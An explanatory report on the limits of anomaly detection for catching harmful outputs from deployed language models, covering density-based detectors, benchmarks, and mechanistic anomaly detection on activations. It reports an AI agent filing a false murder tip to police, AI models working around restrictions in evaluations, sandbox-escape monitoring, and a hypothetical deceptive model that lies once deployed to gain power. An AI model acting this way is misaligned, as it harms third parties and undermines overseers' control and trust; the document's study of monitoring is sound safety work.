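A better choice of µ can help a great deal. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that training a classifier against uniform noise is ineffective for data with many dimensions, because filling the space would take a massive number of samples. In its experiments on images, classification did much better when the example anomalies were natural images. But someone has to choose those images, which means guessing what anomalies look like.

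Harmful outputs can be rare overall and still be densely packed, so rarity alone doesn't ensure that they have low density. Rarity is nonetheless the usual justification for looking at low density. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024), for example, starts from the property that anomalies occur less often than normal data. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) illustrates the problem with an image of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all are close to black, and about one in 1,000 is white. A person would call the white pixels anomalies. But they are all almost exactly the same white, while the black ones are spread over a range of shades 1,000 times as large, so both have the same density. A density-based detector passes the white pixels and flags only a particular dark grey.

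### When harm looks more normal than normal data

Suppose a detector reduces each reply to one number. For harmless replies, these numbers are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For harmful replies, they are also normally distributed with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 0.1, perhaps because an attack makes the model produce many near-copies of one ordinary-looking text. The anomaly score is the distance from the mean.

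An operator who flags everything more than two standard deviations from the mean, as in Gates and Taylor's example of a statistical definition, flags 4.6% of harmless replies and practically no harmful ones. To find the AUROC, write the score of a harmful reply as 0.1 × |Z₁| and that of a harmless one as |Z₂|, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent draws from the standard normal curve. The point (Z₁, Z₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The harmful reply scores higher only if the point lies within arctan(0.1), or 5.7 degrees, of the horizontal axis. Counting both sides of the axis and both directions, this covers 22.8 of the 360 degrees:

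AUROC = (2/π) × arctan(0.1) ≈ 0.06

The detector ranks harmful replies as the most normal, although harmful and harmless replies are easy to distinguish in principle. A likelihood-ratio test, which flags replies within 0.216 of the mean, flags 97% of harmful replies and 17% of harmless ones. The detector fails only because it has no information about where harmful replies lie.

Reversing the score raises the AUROC to 0.94, but the operator would need labelled examples of harm to know to reverse it. Even then, precision would be poor if harm were rare, because the harmful curve is at most ten times as high as the harmless one. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, precision cannot exceed 0.1%.

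*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports a real case similar to this example. The researchers trained models to estimate the density of small photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers a higher density than their training photographs. Averaging five models made almost no difference.

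Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the photographs. The two sets have roughly the same mean pixel value, but pixel values vary less in the house numbers. Making images greyer, which moves every pixel towards the middle, also raised the density the model gave them. But a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs a higher density than house numbers.

The same reversal occurs with harmful text. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) adapted several established methods to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The methods used safe prompts as their baseline. The table gives the AUROC of four methods on three collections of harmful text.

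| Method | Malicious instructions | Hate speech and offensive language | Policy violations in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| NNGuide | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| CIDER | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| FDBD | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.29 |

Reversing ViM's score would raise its AUROC on malicious instructions from 0.14 to 0.86 but lower it on code from 0.79 to 0.21. Neither direction works for both, so an operator would need labels for each kind of harm to choose the direction, including kinds nobody has anticipated.

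### Two ways to find densely packed harm

A typicality test flags items with unusually high or unusually low density, so it doesn't require choosing a direction. In the example of the two curves, it could catch the same 97% of harmful replies without labels. But it would also have to flag the replies far from the mean, which would raise the false positive rate from 17% to 33%.

*Algorithmic Frameworks for the Detection of High Density Anomalies* (2020) treats detecting anomalies in dense regions as a separate problem. It predicts that general-purpose detectors will find these anomalies but also produce many false positives, because the detectors flag isolated items too.

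Scott and Blanchard suggest comparing the clean baseline with unlabelled live traffic. If a share p of the traffic is harmful, its density relative to the baseline is:

(1 − p) + p × h₁(x)/h₀(x)

This rises whenever the likelihood ratio rises, so it ranks items in the same order as the best possible test. The operator doesn't need labelled examples of harm or the value of p, as long as p is above zero. In effect, the detector picks out regions where live traffic is denser than it should be.

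Rarity usually helps an unsupervised detector, but here it is an obstacle because the excess shrinks with p. If 1% of replies in the two-curve example were harmful, the share of traffic within 0.216 of the mean would rise by 0.8 percentage points, and that rise would be twice its standard error after about 9,000 replies. If one reply in 10,000 were harmful, reaching the same threshold would take about 90 million replies, even if the operator knew the harmless curve exactly. A drift of 0.008 percentage points in harmless traffic could also hide the excess or be mistaken for it.

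### Why a perfect density model is not enough

Le Lan and Dinh show that these failures would remain even if the density were estimated perfectly, so better models would not fix them.

They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and computing power, the verdict on an item should not depend on how somebody chose to write it down. A vector describes the same point in ordinary coordinates as in angles and distances, and a perfect classifier gives the same answer for both. Density does not have this property. If an invertible function f converts each value x into a new value, then in one dimension:

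new density at f(x) = old density at x / |f′(x)|

Here f′(x) is the rate at which f stretches the scale around x. Stretching spreads the data out and lowers the density, and squeezing does the opposite.

Changing the scale on which outputs are measured can reverse which ones look more anomalous. For example, if an operator measures the length of replies in words, the density around 10 words might be ten times the density around 1,000 words, so the longer replies look more anomalous. If the operator uses the logarithm of the length instead, the density at each length is multiplied by a factor proportional to that length. The density around 1,000 words is then ten times the density around 10 words, and the short replies look more anomalous. This happens even though the replies are the same and the operator can convert either measurement into the other.

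Le Lan and Dinh take this further with a function that makes the density the same everywhere. In one dimension, it replaces each value with its percentile. Equal-width ranges of percentiles contain equal shares of the data, so the density is constant. On a normal curve, a value four standard deviations above the mean becomes roughly the 99.997th percentile, where the density is the same as at the median. Neither low-density detection nor a typicality test would then flag anything. Under weak conditions, a similar function exists for data with any number of dimensions.

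They also prove that a suitable function can give each point almost any density. With two or more dimensions, a function can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

None of these changes affects the likelihood ratio, because each one divides h₀ and h₁ by the same amount. The choice of representation therefore does not affect whether harmful outputs are distinguishable in principle, but it does affect whether they can be detected by their low density.

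The proofs are for continuous data, and text is discrete. Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary choices, such as how to split text into tokens or sort it into categories, cause similar problems for discrete data. In the earlier bar-chart example from Claude.ai, coursework made up 12% of conversations in February and scored 0.58. If the operator split coursework into 100 equally common subjects and left the other categories alone, each coursework conversation would score 2.58.

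Someone could reasonably reject Le Lan and Dinh's principle on the grounds that engineers choose a representation to specify what matters for detection. Le Lan and Dinh accept that representations carry useful information, but they object to choosing one by default and treating the result as neutral. Their theorems show that the success of density-based detection depends on knowledge from outside the normal data. The theorems don't imply that density will usually fail, because real inputs are rarely designed to mislead a detector.

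That knowledge can be a reason to think that harmful outputs have low density in the chosen representation. It can also be an explicit guess at how anomalies are distributed, in which case the detector uses the ratio between the guessed density and the density of normal data. This ratio does not depend on the representation, but it is only as good as the guess.

More data or a better algorithm cannot replace this knowledge. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites theorems showing that a detector cannot in general learn to recognise out-of-distribution items (those from a different source than the training data) without assumptions about the distributions. Training a detector only on normal data fixes which items it will pass, and all the harmful items might be among them.

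### Features that a model never learned

Modern detectors often take their representation from a neural network trained for another purpose. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how much this limits the detectors. They trained an image classifier to sort aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. They used its features, the numbers it computes just before its final answer, to look for pictures of dogs. A detector based on distance from the training data had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

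Dogs and cats are distinguishable in principle. But the classifier only had to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, which didn't require learning what separates cats from dogs, so its features for the two animals almost entirely overlapped.

To estimate the best result that any detector could get from a given set of features, Li and colleagues trained what they call an oracle. This is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, which an anomaly detector never has. They treat the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for detectors that use those features. (The oracle is linear, so a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.)

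Performance improved only slowly with model size. In a difficult test with new kinds of object, the oracle's error was still above 5% for a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. The anomaly detectors did worse, partly because they gave weight to features irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Keeping only the relevant features improved one common detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the relevant features differed between sets of unfamiliar images, and choosing features for one set made detection worse on others.

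Li and colleagues also show that a better model of normal data can be a worse detector. Suppose normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0, and unfamiliar data follow the same curve with mean 2. A detector with the correct mean flags values far from 0 in both directions and has an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that wrongly sets the mean to an enormous negative number ranks larger values as more anomalous. Its AUROC is higher, at 0.92, because the unfamiliar values happen to be larger on average.

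### Representations chosen for the task

These results don't rule out that a representation could happen to suit the harm in question. Ganguly and colleagues compared two distances on embeddings of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. Ordinary distance from the average safe text gave an AUROC of 0.733. Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the directions according to how much safe texts vary along them, gave 0.944. Both distances used the same embeddings and needed no examples of harm to compute, so the improvement came from the rescaling.

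Their full method, T3, uses three embedding models. It measures how each text's embedding is positioned relative to its nearest neighbours and compares these measurements with those from a baseline of about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. On six collections of toxic text and hate speech, T3's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99. It also reached 0.98 against an attack that disguises harmful requests as innocent questions from a student.

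This is the best evidence here that a detector can distinguish harmful text after learning only from normal data. But the harmful texts came from the test collections, while the safe texts came from the same sources as the baseline. One test collection consists of tweets, for example, while the safe texts are mostly instructions to an assistant. T3 may partly have detected tweets rather than hate, and an operator whose harmless traffic included tweets might get many more false alarms.

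Results were weaker on some harder tests. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, the two versions of T3 had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.58. Ganguly and colleagues also tested pairs of replies to the same conversation, using the replies people preferred as the baseline and the rejected ones as the harmful outputs to detect. Every method they tested, including existing safety classifiers, had an AUROC of about 0.5.

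They attribute this to the baseline, because many preferred replies contained profanity and other toxic content, and the two replies in a pair were often nearly identical. The comparison is an imperfect test of harm, since a rejected reply may merely be less helpful. Still, a monitor of a deployed model has to make a similar comparison, because the harmful and harmless outputs come from the same model, often answer similar requests, and sometimes differ only in context.

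## Unusual outputs and harmful outputs

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson write that intrusion detection research often shows that a detector finds deviations from normal traffic, but not what those deviations mean for whoever runs the network. They call this the semantic gap. The detector reports only abnormal activity, so the operator still has to work out whether it is an attack.

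Their example is a site that tolerates file sharing as long as nobody distributes inappropriate content and the volume isn't excessive. A detector can recognise file-sharing traffic and measure its volume. But the site's managers decide what counts as inappropriate or excessive, and a detector can't infer their judgement from the traffic. Reporting all file sharing would be little help, since the site allows it.

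Unusual network traffic is often not malicious. Gates and Taylor cite a 1990 study of a university department's network in which none of the anomalies was malicious. The causes included a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. A 2005 study found eight kinds of anomaly, of which only four could be malicious. Gates and Taylor suggest instead deciding first which malicious activities matter, then asking which of their characteristics would look anomalous. An operator of an AI system can do the same with harmful outputs.

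### A rare class of ordinary texts

"Improbable" can describe a kind of reply or one particular reply, and the two are easy to confuse. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose every reply is 200 tokens long and every token in it had a probability of one half. Then the probability of any particular reply is:

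(1/2)²⁰⁰ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶¹

This is true of both a pancake recipe and instructions for making a poison. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, the harmful replies have a combined probability of 10⁻⁴, so there must be about 1.6 × 10⁵⁶ of them, compared with about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ harmless ones. Harmful replies are rare here only because there are fewer of them. Each is exactly as probable as a harmless reply, so a detector that flagged improbable texts would have an AUROC of 0.5.

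Real token probabilities vary, so the two groups won't match this neatly. But a model gives a high probability to most of the text it produces, including most of its harmful text.

### A wrong dose in an ordinary answer

People with rheumatoid arthritis take low-dose methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them. A clear, polite 200-token answer that says "once a day" could therefore be fatal.

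Let a token's surprise be log(1/p), where p is its probability. With base-ten logarithms, a token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.3, so a reply of 200 such tokens has a total of about 60. Suppose that totals vary between replies with a standard deviation of 7. If the model gave "week" a probability of 0.99 and "day" a probability of 0.001, writing "day" adds:

log(0.99/0.001) ≈ 3

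That is less than half a standard deviation. If the totals follow a bell curve, a detector that uses them has an AUROC of about 0.62. Looking for the single least likely token doesn't help much either. If one token in 100 is as unlikely as "day" was, 87% of harmless replies of this length contain at least one such token.

Most wrong doses would be even less surprising. Suppose the model gives "day" a probability of 0.001 for 99% of the ways people phrase the question, but 0.9 for the other 1%. About 90% of the wrong doses then come from that 1%, where "day" is the likely word.

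A baseline of medical answers could make detection worse. If "once a day" is the most common dosing instruction, at 60%, and "once a week" makes up 1%, the fatal answer ("once a day") gets a bar-chart score of 0 and the correct one ("once a week") gets 1.8.

Telling the two answers apart requires a fact about methotrexate. A monitor with a drug reference has that fact, and a language model may have learned it in training, but a monitor built on the same model as the chatbot may make the same mistake. Whether the weekly dose is safe for this particular patient also depends on things like kidney function, which the monitor has no information about if the user didn't mention it.

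### A harmless reply in a rarely used language

If 60% of a chatbot's replies are in English and 0.1% are in Burmese, a bar chart of languages gives every Burmese reply a score of 2.8, regardless of its content. The monitor has to assess what the reply means, which a language model can do if it handles Burmese well, but a detector based only on how common each language is cannot. A separate baseline for Burmese would stop replies from scoring high just for being in Burmese, but the operator would have far fewer examples to build it from.

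Ganguly and colleagues report that their detector T3, which learns only from safe text, works across languages. On a collection of toxic prompts, one version had an AUROC of about 0.98 in each of 14 languages. DuoGuard, a trained classifier, did slightly better in five of them, including English and Chinese, but its AUROC in Russian was 0.83.

However, the harmless prompts came from OpenAssistant, the same collection as T3's baseline, while the harmful ones came from a separate benchmark. Ganguly and colleagues describe the baseline as English. If so, a detector that flagged all German text would have scored just as well on the German part of the test. A test would have to include harmless German replies to show whether T3 flags them.

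### The same explanation for a defender and an intruder

Suppose someone who maintains a web server and someone who plans to break into it both ask a chatbot how attackers exploit a known flaw in the server, and both get the same reply. Any detector that reads only the reply must give both copies the same score. If one in 50 people who ask plans to break in, flagging the reply has a precision of 2%.

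The missing information is who controls the server and what the person will do next. An operator may partly know who controls the server, for instance if it verifies that business customers own the systems they test. The rest of the conversation can also help, as when a user mentions a stolen password. But an intruder can claim to be a defender, and the operator usually can't see what people do after they close the chat.

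The monitor may have more information when the model is acting as an agent. If the model itself sends commands to the server, the monitor can compare the server's address with a list of systems the customer is allowed to test.

An operator could avoid the problem by counting the explanation as harmful no matter who receives it. The operator could then judge harm from the text alone, but the 49 in 50 people who had a legitimate use for the explanation would lose access to it.

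### Harm spread over many messages

Suppose a companion chatbot slowly turns some of its users against their friends. It never says anything extreme, but it often casts doubt on a friend's motives. Such remarks appear in 25% of its replies in harmful conversations and 5% of its replies in harmless ones, where they may be good advice. Flagging every reply that contains one would therefore miss three quarters of the replies in harmful conversations and still flag some in harmless ones.

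Counting these remarks across a conversation works much better. Over 40 replies, a harmless conversation averages two and a harmful one ten. If replies are independent, a monitor that flags conversations with six or more catches 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1.4% of the harmless ones.

The monitor has this information only if it can connect the messages, which it can't do if it scores each reply by itself. If the user starts a new chat every evening, the operator has to link chats by account, and even that may fail if someone spreads a harmful project over several accounts.

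The monitor also needs a description of the harm to determine which remarks to count. Without one, an anomaly detector might track 1,000 kinds of remark. If each had a 1.4% chance of exceeding its frequency limit in a harmless conversation, about 14 would exceed it on average.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), the model filled in a form to say it might have information about one of the murders.

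For an agent with this job, filling in a form was probably routine. The address was new, but so were nearly all the others, because the pages were random. A detector that flagged new addresses would therefore flag almost every visit. For example, if 9,900 of 10,000 earlier visits were to sites that appeared only once, the Good–Turing rule gives about a 99% chance that the next site is new.

The action was harmful because the police form was real and the model had nothing to report. A monitor that could read the page and the agent's transcript would have had enough information to detect this. It would also have needed an instruction to look for false statements to real organisations, or at least for actions that affect people outside the test.

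Anthropic reported the incident to the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The 81 days between the tip and the report include the time taken to find the incident and to report it. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes actions that Claude took on real websites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

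Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, an earlier report on different incidents, gives more detail on how the company searches for such behaviour. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent evaluations to look for sandbox escapes, in which a model breaks out of its isolated test environment, and for mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes. In the evaluations that used its sandbox tooling, it found no escapes but several setup mistakes that models had used. Anthropic also built a real-time classifier. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

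These checks look for behaviour that somebody has described in advance, which helps with the semantic gap. But even a perfect check for escapes could have missed the police tip, which didn't require an escape because using web pages was the agent's job.

### Where the harmless examples come from

These cases were designed to be hard, and much harmful text may still be unusual. The best test would train a detector only on harmless text and check whether it flags otherwise similar harmful text. Most of T3's tests don't meet this standard because their harmful and harmless texts come from different sources.

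Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the anomaly detection tests in *TAD-Bench* from six existing collections of labelled text, taking the ordinary and unwanted texts for each test from the same collection. They kept only enough unwanted texts to make up about 3% of each test, then tried eight detectors on embeddings from eight models. Ganguly and colleagues also took harmful texts for their tests from two of these collections, one of hate speech and one of offensive tweets called OLID.

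The table compares the AUROCs. The middle column shows results for a simple detector that Ganguly and colleagues ran for comparison. It measures a text's distance from its nearest neighbours in the baseline. The last column shows Cao and colleagues' best result, which came from a similar detector.

| Harmful texts | T3, harmless texts from other sources | Nearest neighbours, harmless texts from other sources | Best result, harmless texts from the same collection |
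|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| OLID | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The difference between the last two columns suggests that the source of the harmless texts matters a lot. The comparison is imperfect because the embedding models differ and Cao and colleagues' detectors learned from unlabelled data that included the unwanted texts. Their OLID test also had only 21 offensive tweets, so its AUROC of 0.56 has a standard error of about 0.06 and can't be distinguished from the 0.5 expected from guessing.

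Ganguly and colleagues' results also show that these methods respond strongly to topic. When the researchers used mathematics as the safe baseline and tested on subjects such as cooking and philosophy, nearly all the methods did extremely well, even some that had done badly on harmful text. A detector trained only on mathematics treats even a harmless recipe as an anomaly.

Topic may explain some of T3's best results too. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on prompts that violated policies on code or human resources, but the harmless prompts were general instructions, not ordinary questions about those subjects. In another test, on the WildGuardMix dataset, a prompt counted as harmful if it was labelled either "harmful" or "adversarial", so flagging a harmless request written in the style of an attack counted as a correct detection. T3's AUROC on the human-labelled part was between 0.86 and 0.89.

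Among the tests with good results, the one with the most closely matched harmful and harmless prompts used OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse because they sound dangerous. T3 was trained on 3,500 of these and tested on 1,500 others, along with 600 toxic prompts from the same benchmark. One version of T3 scored 0.934, about the same as DuoGuard's 0.931. This is fairly good evidence that harmful requests can stand out even among harmless ones on similar subjects, although the two groups may still differ in wording.

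When set to catch 95% of toxic prompts, however, T3's two versions also flagged 22% and 25% of the harmless ones, while the trained classifier Llama Guard flagged 15%. If one prompt in 10,000 were toxic, the better version of T3 would raise more than 2,000 false alarms for each toxic prompt it caught.

### Comparison with trained classifiers

T3 compares best with trained classifiers when the task is detecting toxic text and hate speech. On five of six collections, one version of T3 had a higher AUROC than every trained classifier in the comparison. On the sixth, Google's Perspective API scored slightly higher, 0.971 to 0.968.

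The results are more mixed for requests for harmful help and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The table gives the AUROC of the better version of T3 and the best of the trained classifiers on each collection.

| Collection | T3 | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| HarmBench | 0.81 | 0.89 |
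| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Picking the best of several classifiers for each row favours the classifiers, since an operator has to choose one in advance. But T3 benefits because some classifiers gave only a verdict, which Ganguly and colleagues converted into a fixed number. Llama Guard's AUROC on the hate speech collection rose from 0.62 to 0.84 when they used its probabilities instead.

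Ganguly and colleagues also tried giving T3 information about meaning by having a language model write a safety analysis of each prompt, which they put in front of the prompt before computing the embedding. On OR-Bench, this lowered the AUROC of the better version from 0.934 to 0.858. They suspect that the explicit safety labels made borderline harmless prompts look more like harmful ones. T3 only measures distance from normal text, so an analysis that relies on knowing what "unsafe" means is of little use to it.

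### Why rare harm would weaken T3

T3 takes four measurements of each text in each embedding. Two depend on whether the text lies close to baseline texts. The other two depend on the rest of the test texts, because T3 draws a ball around the text just large enough to contain its k nearest neighbours among them, then checks how much of the baseline falls inside.

When a hateful tweet is tested with thousands of other hateful tweets, its neighbours are close, so the ball is small and may contain no baseline texts, which makes the tweet look unusual. But suppose the same tweet arrives with 1,000 harmless prompts and k is 5. The ball must then be large enough to include five harmless prompts. Since these resemble the baseline, the ball will also contain about five in every 1,000 baseline texts, which is the share Ganguly and colleagues' theorem predicts for a safe text. These two measurements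 then give no sign that the tweet is harmful.

Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on four collections, with either all four measurements or only the two that use the baseline. At a detection rate of 95%, the false positive rate was at most 1.6% with all four and between 21% and 35% with only those two. They didn't test T3 on traffic in which harm is rare, but its false positive rate there should be closer to the second range. Their speed test in a live serving system used batches of 32 texts, which would almost never contain two harmful texts if one text in 10,000 is harmful.

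So T3 works best when harmful texts arrive together, whereas the usual assumption is that they are rare. An operator might still find it useful during an attack, when many similar requests arrive at once.

### Harm with a recognisable style

Spam is the clearest case of unwanted text that looks unusual. Cao and colleagues' best AUROC on email spam was 0.96. One example is an advertisement for painkillers in which nearly every word is misspelled, presumably to get past filters, but the misspellings make it stand out to an anomaly detector.

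Even with spam, results depend on the embedding and the detector. *Text-ADBench* (2025) reports AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.96 on spam text messages. In Cao and colleagues' tests, a nearest-neighbour detector scored only 0.17 on text-message spam with one OpenAI embedding. The detector's training data included spam messages, which often resemble one another, so each had close neighbours and looked normal.

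The best AUROC for detecting fake news was 0.95 on false claims about COVID-19 but 0.79 on LIAR2, another collection of false statements. Cao and colleagues suggest that the COVID-19 claims differed from real news in tone and phrasing, while spotting the false statements in LIAR2 often requires outside knowledge, as does spotting the wrong dose of methotrexate.

Style is therefore a useful signal when the people or programs that produce harmful text write in a distinctive way. An operator could reasonably use an anomaly detector to catch garbled text or a flood of near-identical advertisements. But language models write fluent prose by default, so a spammer who uses one can avoid the spelling mistakes that might otherwise help a detector flag the text.

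### Adding a description of harm

*JailDAM* (2025) falls between anomaly detection and a trained classifier. It looks for attacks on models that accept both images and text. Its detector trains only on safe inputs, but it also stores written policies on harmful content in a memory and compares each input with them. The detector updates this memory as new inputs arrive, so it may adapt to new attacks, though an operator would have to make sure that it doesn't gradually learn to accept them.

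The policies partly define what counts as harmful, which a baseline does not do, and they don't require anyone to collect examples of harm. They would help most when the harm is visible in the input. They would not include facts such as who owns a server or whether a patient has kidney disease.

There is still very little evidence on whether anomaly detection can tell a single deployed model's harmful replies from its harmless ones, which is the case that matters most to an operator. Most of the experiments above use prompts, tweets or emails that people or benchmark designers wrote. The closest test is Ganguly and colleagues' imperfect one on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, where no method did much better than guessing. In a better test, reviewers would label a deployed model's replies, and the detector would be trained only on the harmless ones. The test would also include many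 harmless replies on sensitive subjects and in uncommon languages.

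## Whether a model's internal activity gives harmful outputs away

The detectors in the previous section mostly work from text or text embeddings, so they can miss a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose of methotrexate. But the model's activations might be unusual when it produces such an answer, even if the text looks ordinary. This is the strongest reason to hope that a monitor could find harmful outputs without examples of harm.

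### The same output for a different reason

Paul Christiano set out this idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes his work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

In the example, a model predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. A monitor that checks only the prediction can't tell these cases apart. Mechanistic anomaly detection learns from trusted cases how the model normally produces an output, then flags new cases in which the model produces that output differently.

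An anomaly here is an unusual way of handling an input, rather than an unusual input. ARC notes that a model may handle a strange input normally, and that it may also handle an innocuous one anomalously. In principle, a detector would not flag a harmless reply in Burmese if the model produced it in the usual way.

ARC also hopes to catch deceptive models. Such a model might give accurate answers in training because it has concluded that it must do so to survive, then give false ones once deployed to gain power. ARC expects different mechanisms to produce the two behaviours, but this isn't certain. If the model always does whatever serves its long-term aim, the same reason underlies both the accurate and the false answers, and a detector that groups reasons broadly would flag neither. A detector that distinguishes reasons more finely would catch the false answers but also flag many harmless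 outputs that are merely new.

Honest mistakes are a clearer example of harmful outputs that monitoring activations could miss. A model that has learned the wrong dose probably recalls it the same way it recalls correct ones, so its activations may not be unusual.

ARC wanted a formal explanation of how a model's weights produce its behaviour, but did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", so its appendix uses a simple case in which the explanation is a list of separate reasons. Suppose that in the training data the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it (90% of cases), because a guard stops a thief (9.9%) or because somebody has tampered with the cameras (0.1%). The operator doesn't know which reasons are bad, but knows that bad ones account for at most a fraction ε of the cases. The method flags a new case if its reason is missing from at least one set of reasons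 that covers at least 1 − ε of the training cases.

If ε is 0.5%, a set can leave out tampering but not the guard, so the method flags only tampering. At 10% it also flags the guard, and at 0.05%, which is too low, it flags neither. The method therefore works only if harm is rare in the training data and each harmless reason is fairly common. A clever new defence that never appeared in training would look as suspicious as tampering, and ARC considers this the more severe problem.

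### Alice, Bob and the Mahalanobis distance

In experiments, researchers use a simpler substitute for explanations. They fit a statistical model to a model's activations on trusted data and flag activations that fit badly. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using models they had trained to answer questions in two different ways.

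Johnston and colleagues adapted a collection of question sets in which each question comes with a name. They fine-tuned, or trained further, two open models (Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) on each set to answer correctly for "Alice" and follow a faulty rule for "Bob". For addition questions, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 makes 36.

With only two names, a detector could succeed just by flagging any name other than Alice. The researchers therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, and separated the detector's training data from its test data in several ways.

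| | Trusted data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Four Alice-like names | Twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names |
| Difficulty | Easiest quarter of questions | Hardest quarter of questions |
| Behaviour | Correct answers | Correct answers and the faulty rule |

The detector had to treat the correct mode as normal on harder questions with new names, and flag the faulty mode without having been given an example of it. This is similar to when people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones.

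One of the main scores was the Mahalanobis distance. Let x be the list of activations for a new item, μ the average list on trusted data, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Then:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both equal 1, the distance is about 1.0. If one equals 1 and the other −1, the distance is about 4.5, even though each activation is as close to its mean as before. The home camera's bar charts missed this kind of anomaly, in which only the combination is new.

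Johnston and colleagues tested detectors in two settings. In the online setting, a detector learns only from trusted data, which is necessary for catching a new kind of behaviour the first time it occurs. In the offline setting, it also learns from the unlabelled test data. The best offline score, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that trusted data vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test data vary most, since a group of anomalies would increase the variation in that direction. The score combines an item's distance along that direction with its Mahalanobis distance.

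| Mean AUROC across tasks | Best offline | Best online | Online Mahalanobis distance on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.936 | 0.852 | 0.816 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.791 | 0.762 | 0.741 |

These averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the AUROC for some of them, averaged over detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
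| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the weak results outside arithmetic have other explanations. Llama did not properly learn the faulty rule on three of the other tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. In the population task, the correct answer for Alice-like names was always "true" on easy questions and never "true" on hard ones. This accidental shift could make any detector less accurate. But Llama did learn the faulty rule for sentiment, and the detectors still did little better than guessing.

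Adding names also made detection harder. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, results with the larger set of names were no better on any task except modular addition, and were often much worse. Some of the earlier success probably came from recognising the name.

One result does support the idea behind the method. The best detectors separated the two modes about as well on questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer as on the others. For Mistral, the AUROC was 0.926 where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.964 where they disagreed. So the detector was responding to something about the mode, not only to wrong answers. But an operator looking for harm would count a flag on a correct answer as a false alarm.

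### Trusted data and common anomalies

The experiment supplied trusted data and did not make anomalies rare. Johnston and colleagues point out that quantum entropy came from work that assumed rare anomalies and no trusted data, the opposite of their own setup.

The offline results depend heavily on this. Suppose that, after rescaling, trusted items have a variance of 1 in every direction, and that anomalies lie four standard deviations away from them in one direction. If a share p of the test items are anomalies, the variance in that direction is:

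1 + p × (1 − p) × 4²

If half the items are anomalies, the variance is 5, which is easy to notice. If one in 10,000 is an anomaly, the variance is 1.0016. Even an operator who knew which direction to check would need about three million items before the extra 0.0016 was twice its standard error. On Mistral's sentiment task, quantum entropy reached an AUROC of 0.975, while the online detectors averaged 0.49. An operator whose model rarely produces harmful outputs should therefore expect results closer to those of the online detectors.

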